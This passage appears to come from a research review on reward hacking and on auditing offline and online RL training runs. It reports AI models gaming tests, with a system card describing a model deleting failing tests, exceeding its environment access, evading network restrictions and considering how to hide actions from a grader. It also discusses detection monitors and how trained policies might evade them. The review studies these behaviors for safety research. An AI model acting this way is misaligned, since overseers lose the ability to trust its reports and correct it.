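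Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated situations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this with an offline stage. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. They then trained the model with GRPO on coding problems with incorrect tests.

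Before GRPO, the documents seemed to have worked, since the model endorsed the new view of hacking and defended it in debates. But in nearly every run, the model then learned to hack within 10–15 steps, faster than without the documents, and it behaved worse on tests that included opportunities for blackmail and for framing a colleague. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them. An offline stage can therefore look successful when tested and still make the next stage more dangerous. Telling the model during GRPO that hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misbehavior.

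A different risk is that imitation improves the training score without improving general ability. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model that differed only in their starting point. A model that had first imitated an expert's solutions to the training tasks earned more training reward than the base model but did no better on new tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then amplified. This could look similar to reward hacking to a developer who sees only the training reward rise, although it is a different problem.

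### Does a cautious start backfire?

Besides choosing the offline data, developers can choose how far the offline stage may move the model from its reference policy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy makes later reward hacking worse, even though it should keep the model's answers close to the ones a reward model can judge accurately.

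They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, the strength of this penalty. They then trained each model online with mathematics questions from GSM8K. The proxy reward was the average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

Sahoo and colleagues measured damage using the proxy reward minus the true reward, each divided by its starting value. They added up this gap over the run, counting negative gaps as zero.

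| Offline β | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

In the proposed mechanism, a stronger penalty lowers the policy's entropy, so its answers become less varied. The reward models then disagree more about these answers, and online training exploits the disagreement.

The evidence for this is very weak. Three numbers have six possible orders, so the predicted order would appear by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the trend, which three points can't support. They give no results from repeated runs, though they recommend at least three seeds for future benchmarks.

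The online stage also differed across the three models. Its KL penalty coefficient is proportional to the offline β, so before rescaling it was almost eight times as large in the strictest run as in the loosest. A stronger online penalty should normally reduce hacking, so this doesn't explain the result. But because both stages varied, the experiment doesn't show that the offline stage caused the difference.

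The measurements don't fit the proposed mechanism either. After DPO, entropy was 0.81–0.82 in all three models. During online training, the strictest model's entropy rose slightly instead of collapsing. According to the paper's conclusion, low entropy pushes answers outside the reward models' training distribution, but by the paper's own measure the strictest model's answers were the closest to that distribution.

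The theory has a more basic error. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls or stays the same as β increases, but their proof derives the opposite. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and one of them has a reward higher by 1. With the formula behind DPO, a β of 0.310 gives the better answer a probability of 96%, and a β of 2.379 gives it 60%. Entropy is therefore higher with the larger β, at 0.67 nats instead of 0.16. If the reference policy already favors one answer, entropy can rise or fall as β increases, but the proof leaves out the reference policy's probabilities.

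The damage measure may be the biggest problem. The gap was negative most of the time, meaning the true reward had grown more than the proxy reward relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that the proxy overestimates performance.

In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million, most likely because the model got no questions right in the first measurement. The formula adds a constant of about one ten-millionth to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as a three-million-fold improvement. If so, the measure recorded no damage whenever this model got any questions right, however much it was exploiting the reward models, and the lowest damage score is an artifact of a bad first batch.

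Low entropy after an offline stage is still a concern. In *POPE* (2026), imitation before reinforcement learning caused a lasting drop in entropy, and the model solved fewer hard problems than it did with the paper's own method. The iterated RLHF study also linked low entropy to policies that didn't recover after a correction. But a policy with less varied answers should be less likely to find a new exploit, so low entropy could increase or decrease reward hacking overall.

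### What a better experiment would hold fixed

*Countdown-Code* makes a good case that contaminated offline data can cause later hacking, at least for an easy exploit that works on every problem. Its evidence that clean data is safe comes from one model that wasn't inclined to hack. *Pessimism's Paradox* gives developers no good reason to prefer a weaker penalty, and its suggested optimum of β = 1.08 comes from fitting a three-parameter curve to three points.

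A decisive experiment would run the same online training on at least four versions of one model: the original, one trained offline on clean data, one trained offline on the same data with a known share of hacks, and one trained offline on the clean data with a stronger penalty. It should include models that learn to hack without any offline stage, since any protection against hacking from clean data would be visible only in those models.

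The online stage would need to be identical for every version, including the KL coefficient and the reference model, because its settings also affect how soon hacking becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs of reinforcement learning on programming problems with loopholes and recorded when hacking reached half of all answers. A model that hacked more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled for each and the learning rate all changed the timing. They nearly doubled the time it took to reach that point by choosing a better order for the same problems.

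Results also vary a lot by chance. Predictions of the median timing of five runs, based on five other runs with identical settings, were off by 24% on average. The three-way comparison in *Pessimism's Paradox* used only one run per starting point, so it could detect only a very large effect.

As in the earlier comparisons, models trained with and without an offline first stage should be compared at the same true performance, not after the same number of training steps. A model that learned to solve more problems honestly offline may hack less only because it has less reward left to gain. That would still be a real benefit, but a developer who responds by moving on to harder problems would lose some of it.

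## What can an auditor check in each kind of training?

Offline training lets an auditor read all the data before the model learns from it. It also provides a clear way to work out what removing a sample would have changed. Developers can record an online run just as completely, but the model has usually learned from the data before anyone reads it. Reading the data early only helps if reviewers can recognize a problem, and the evidence on whether they can is not encouraging.

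Auditing a training run involves four tasks:

- inspecting the data before any update uses it
- reconstructing what happened during the run
- tracing a behavior to the samples that caused it
- predicting how the model would have turned out without a particular sample

| Task | Filtered imitation | Expert iteration | PPO-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect data before updates | The whole dataset at once | One round at a time | One batch at a time, usually with an automated monitor |
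| Reconstruct the run | From the starting model and the ordered data | The same, for every round | From a complete ordered log |
| Trace a behavior to samples | Standard methods apply | Standard methods apply within a round | Approximate methods, mostly within a round |
| Predict the effect of removing a sample | Retrain without it | Retrain within a round, but resample all later rounds | Rerun everything after it, or estimate |

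Offline preference training is much like filtered imitation on all four tasks. But DPO can make answers outside the dataset more likely, so an auditor learns less about what the model will write from reading the stored pairs.

### Reading a sample of the data

An auditor can find out whether hacks are common in a dataset by reading a random sample of it. If 1% of the answers are hacks, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The contaminated dataset in *Countdown-Code* had about 1.2%, so someone who carefully read 300 of its examples would almost certainly have found a hack before any model trained on them. Rarer hacks take much more reading. If only one answer in 10,000 is a hack, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 answers to have the same chance of finding one.

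In filtered imitation, a single policy generates all the answers, so an auditor can describe them with one sample. Expert iteration needs a new sample each round, so five rounds at 300 answers per sample require 1,500 answers. An online run with 1,000 updates has 1,000 slightly different policies. Because hacks usually spread over many updates, an auditor might sample only every fiftieth batch, for a total of 6,000 answers.

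Time is a bigger problem than the number of answers. One person needs ten hours to read 300 answers at two minutes each. Li and colleagues timed asynchronous runs that made an update every 26 seconds, or almost 1,400 in ten hours. Pausing training for each of the 20 checks would add 200 hours to a run that otherwise takes about seven. More readers would help, but only an automated monitor can realistically check every batch before the update.

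### Can reviewers recognize a hack?

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well language models spot hacks in coding transcripts. Their benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the detection method of the same name that Wang and colleagues compared with GRIFT. It contains 517 transcripts averaging 26 turns, and 249 of them are honest. The hacks cover 54 types, from editing tests to manipulating timeouts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers reviewed them, accepting about 81%.

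The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest transcripts. With nearly equal numbers of each, random guessing would score about 50%, so 45% is very poor. When Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it never flagged an honest one, but it missed a large share of the hacks.

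The detectors did fairly well at naming the type of hack when a program targeted or modified its tests, scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 on hacks that depend on intent and context, such as exploiting leaked information or misusing a tool. They often treated a hack as legitimate because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the coding agent had disclosed taking a shortcut.

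Detection improved when there were more transcripts to compare and when more of them were honest. Similarly, GRIFT's clustering got worse once most answers were hacks. Both results suggest that inspection works best on answers from a policy that seldom hacks, which favors checking data from the reference policy, before training has made an exploit common.

The benchmark probably understates what a well-prepared auditor can do now. Its detectors date from January 2026, and they had to look for any kind of hack. In the LeetCode experiments, a judge model looking for one known loophole caught most of the hacks, though it also raised many false alarms. But the benchmark's transcripts are synthetic, and a policy trained against a monitor might learn to write hacks that are harder to detect.

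### Traits in data that looks clean

Sometimes the training text contains nothing for a reviewer to find. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its limits in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student model then trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers by ordinary imitation, without the instruction about the animal. When the researchers asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

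The effect depended heavily on the system prompt. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The rate was 8.9% before training.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
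| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

An auditor who trained the model with the ChatGPT prompt and tested it with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it had almost no preference for wolves. A developer should therefore test a model under the training system prompt as well as others.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest when these matrices were of medium size, though the best size varied by animal. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. They also found no effect with Llama 3.1.

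This makes subliminal learning less worrying for developers who train all the weights, but the tests covered only harmless preferences in small models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT models they fine-tuned through OpenAI, which doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so it's unclear whether LoRA explains those cases.

In filtered imitation, the teacher and the student start as the same model, which is one of the conditions for subliminal learning. Clean-looking data can also pass on traits in other ways, as with Olmo 3's sycophancy and the perfect-labels experiment. A reviewer could have noticed the suspicious reasoning in the perfect-labels data, but not a preference for wolves in a list of numbers. Inspecting the data therefore can't replace testing the trained model.

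### What one developer found in its training transcripts

Anthropic describes a large review of training data in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The company sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Tools built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

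The review found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, to download data that made its task easier, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In about 0.2% of episodes, it gained more access to its environment than it was supposed to have, for example by reaching a command line through an interface meant only for clicking and typing. It also sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the problem.

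A person reading 1,000 random episodes would have about a 10% chance of seeing a successful download, while 300,000 episodes should include about 30. So automated review at this scale can find behavior that spot checks would miss. The true rates may be higher, because the tools count only the cases they detect.

An auditor who reads only the written transcript can also miss some of the model's reasoning. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found a few training episodes in which the model considered, without writing it down, how a grader would score its work. In one case, it considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

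Training can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of one model's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. A model whose reasoning affects its reward could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic says the reasoning is generally readable and predicts the model's actions, but acknowledges that the error could have influenced how the model uses it.

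An auditor should check the text the reward function receives as well as the text the model writes. With a fixed dataset, the auditor can do this before training if the developer stores each score with the exact text that produced it. In an online run, a mismatch between the two texts can affect many updates before anyone finds it.

Before allowing wider internal use of the model as an agent, Anthropic also spent 24 hours testing it for alignment problems, including by reviewing its recent behavior in training. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviors only later, through monitored use inside the company. Many of them were rare and occurred in long tasks that the test didn't cover well.

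### Reconstructing a run

An auditor can still find out what happened in online training by retraining on the saved data in its original order, which reproduces the run almost exactly, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. This requires a log of the starting weights, the training settings, and every batch with its scores, in order.

Such a log takes little storage when answers are short. The text from a run with 4.1 million rollouts takes up about 16 gigabytes, assuming 1,000 tokens per rollout and four bytes per token. Agents that work for hours produce much longer transcripts. In asynchronous training, the log should also record which version of the policy generated each answer.

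With this log, an auditor can find the first hard-coded program, see what reward it earned and trace how hard-coding spread. A developer could then restart from a copy of the model saved before the problem began. But by then, the model has already trained on the hacks, and it may have been in use for weeks.

Offline training needs good records too. An auditor with only the final dataset from the perfect-labels experiment would have missed the deleted system prompt, which was part of the cause. Developers should keep the original prompts, the rejected answers and the filter's decisions along with the answers the model trained on.

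### Tracing a behavior to its samples

Searching the data for copies of an exploit is the simplest way to find its source, but a model can also learn a behavior from samples that don't look like it. Data attribution methods instead estimate how much each sample contributed. TracIn, a common method for fixed datasets, compares the direction in parameter space that would make the behavior more likely with the direction in which training on a sample moved the model. The sample's score is the dot product of the two, multiplied by the learning rate and added up over every update that used the sample. A positive score means the sample pushed the model towards the behavior.

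*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) adapts TracIn to PPO by applying it to one round at a time. PPO trains on a fixed batch within each round, so the usual calculation still applies. The behavior being traced can be a particular action in a particular situation, such as a language model writing a hard-coded program, or an estimate of future reward.

The team tested the method on six small environments, including a driving simulator. In the simulator, they traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had turned out better than expected, or another action had turned out worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar traffic situations. Once learning had nearly finished, the influence scores were mostly noise. An auditor looking for the source of an exploit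 would need data from the period when it was spreading, because the latest batches may contain very little useful information.

Hu and colleagues also used the scores to remove harmful records before each update. With this filtering, training needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. When they trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text, the method removed about half of the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

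These are good results for training, but this filter, like others based on the proxy reward, would tend to keep successful hacks. To look for hacks, an auditor would have to choose the hack itself as the behavior or use an independent measure of the true reward.

The researchers also acknowledge that their scores lack "a clear counterfactual interpretation". A score describes how a sample contributed to one round, so an auditor can't use it to tell what the final model would have been like without that sample.

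### Replay and intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows two ways to determine what a sample changed. Both start by deleting the effect of one sample from the middle of a run. In replay, the auditor then trains the altered model on the original later data. In intervention, the altered model collects new data from that point on.

The two approaches agree for a fixed dataset because no later data depend on the model. They can differ in online training, where a sample changes both the model and the data the model produces next. The same text can also have different effects at different points in a run, so Rege examines one particular use of a sample rather than its text in general.

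The main example is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of two arms and sometimes gets a reward. Let p be the probability of picking arm 1, and let η be the step size. If the learner picks arm 1 and gets a reward, the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], rise by η/p. If it picks arm 0 and gets a reward, the log-odds fall by η/(1 − p). Without a reward, they don't change.

The learner starts with p at 25%. In round 1, it picks arm 1 and gets a reward. With a step size of about 0.275, this raises p to exactly 50%. Without that sample, p would still be 25% in round 2. Now suppose that arm 1 always pays, arm 0 pays 95% of the time, and the second step size is 1.5. Round 2 can go in three ways:

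| Round 2 | Chance with the sample | Chance without it | Final p with the sample | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 50% | 25% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Arm 0, reward | 47.5% | 71.25% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Arm 0, no reward | 2.5% | 3.75% | 50% | 25% |

The average final p is 51.1% with the sample. Replay uses the final values without the sample but keeps the old chances, which gives 52.3%. Intervention also uses the new chances, which gives 28.8%. An auditor using replay would conclude that the sample slightly lowered p, when it raised p by 22 percentage points.

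Replay gives the wrong result because the size of an update depends on how unlikely the choice was. Without the first sample, arm 1 would be less likely in round 2, so a reward for picking it would have twice the effect. Replay includes this larger effect, but it doesn't account for the fact that the learner would pick arm 1 only half as often.

The mistake could matter a lot for reward hacking. Suppose arm 1 is a hard-coded program that always passes its tests, and arm 0 is an honest attempt that passes 95% of the time. The first hack raised the final hacking rate from 29% to 51%, but an auditor who deleted it and replayed the log would conclude that it had made later hacking slightly less common.

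Rege proves that the two answers can have opposite signs, using a rewarded choice like the one above. In the paper's informal explanation, a reward of zero instead steers the learner towards the better arm. That can't happen under the paper's update rule, since a reward of zero changes nothing, but the proof doesn't depend on the explanation.

### Why a better log doesn't solve the problem

More replay data can't close this gap in general. Rege constructs pairs of environments in which every possible replay gives the same result but intervention gives different results. In one pair, the final outcome has a 50% chance of being 1 in both environments. Intervening to delete the first sample lowers that chance to 12% in one environment and raises it to 88% in the other. An auditor can't tell the two apart by replay, because the altered learner never affects what happens next in a replay.

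Reweighting the original data can still give the right answer if the learner affects later data only through its own choices and an auditor knows the probability of each choice. Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts with a frozen checker seems to meet these conditions, since the prompts and the scoring rule don't change with the policy.

The reweighting would be impractical over a long run because the probability ratios multiply across all the later choices. They can produce huge weights even for a single long answer, and a run can contain millions of answers. The theorem also requires the whole distribution of possible runs, but a developer usually has the log of only one run.

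Replay also becomes accurate when the steps are small enough. For a fixed number of rounds, its error shrinks with the square of the step size. But the result requires the policy's probabilities to stay well away from zero and one, so it doesn't cover an exploit that appears in one in a million answers or in almost all of them.

An auditor with access to the developer's systems can test the sample's effect more directly by restarting training from a saved copy of the model, leaving out the sample and letting the new policy generate its own data. The auditor has to redo the rest of the run, and do so more than once to separate the sample's effect from chance. Retraining on a fixed dataset may also need repeating, but it doesn't require any new answers or scores.

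### Attribution in expert iteration

Within one round of expert iteration, the data are fixed before training starts, so replay and intervention give the same result. An auditor can delete a kept answer, retrain from the start of the round and compare the new policy with the original. If the auditor deletes the answer before best-of-n selection, the answer with the next-highest score takes its place. The auditor can easily identify that replacement from the log if the developer saved the rejected answers and their scores.

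The problem returns over multiple rounds. Suppose one of the 10,000 answers kept in round 1 of best-of-16 is a rare exploit. If the exploit always gets the highest score and each new policy copies its data perfectly, the exploit will make up more than 99% of the selected answers by round 5. If deleting that answer left the exploit at its original rate of one in a million, four more rounds would raise its share to only about 6%.

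Replay would miss this almost completely, because the data for rounds 2 to 5 would still contain many examples of the exploit. STaR retrains the original model in every round, so the final model depends only on the last round's data. Replay would therefore show exactly zero effect for every sample from an earlier round, including the one that started the problem.

As a compromise, an auditor can let the altered policy generate new data for a limited number of rounds and use the old data after that. Rege gives bounds on the resulting error. In expert iteration, the auditor would delete a sample and then resample for one or two rounds, which would at least show whether the exploit starts to spread more slowly.

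### Estimates across several online rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate the effect of removing a sample on later rounds of PPO without rerunning them. They start with the small change that the removal makes to the model's parameters, then follow this change through the later updates. If Δ is the change so far, and Δ₀ is its value at the start of the current round, each update in a later round turns Δ into

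A · Δ + B · Δ₀.

The matrix A describes how the altered model responds to the same data, and B describes the effect of the different data that the altered model collects. Without B, the calculation approximates replay.

An auditor may reach a different conclusion about a sample by measuring its influence over more than one round. In a simulated lunar landing task, some samples that steadied the lander seemed harmful over a short period but were beneficial in the long run.

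The team tested the estimates on two simulated walking tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed groups of samples, retrained for two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, where 1 would mean the method ordered the effects correctly.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
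| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without B | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF clearly did better than TracIn, but a correlation of 0.2 is far too low for an auditor to blame a particular sample with any confidence.

The version without B did as well as the full one, which suggests that changes in the collected data hardly mattered here. This is consistent with the bandit example, where the learner took huge steps. But two rounds give changes in the data very little time to build up. Liu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the effect can stay small for longer, assuming the learning rate keeps shrinking, but they say it may be larger in other settings.

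Even rough scores are useful for choosing training data. On six control tasks, training without the worst-scoring samples matched ordinary PPO with an average of 43% fewer rollouts. In training, GPT-Neo also became less toxic more than three times as fast as it did with the standard method.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested their methods on reward hacking. A good test would be to plant a known exploit in one early answer, let it spread through an online run, and see whether either method could find that answer.
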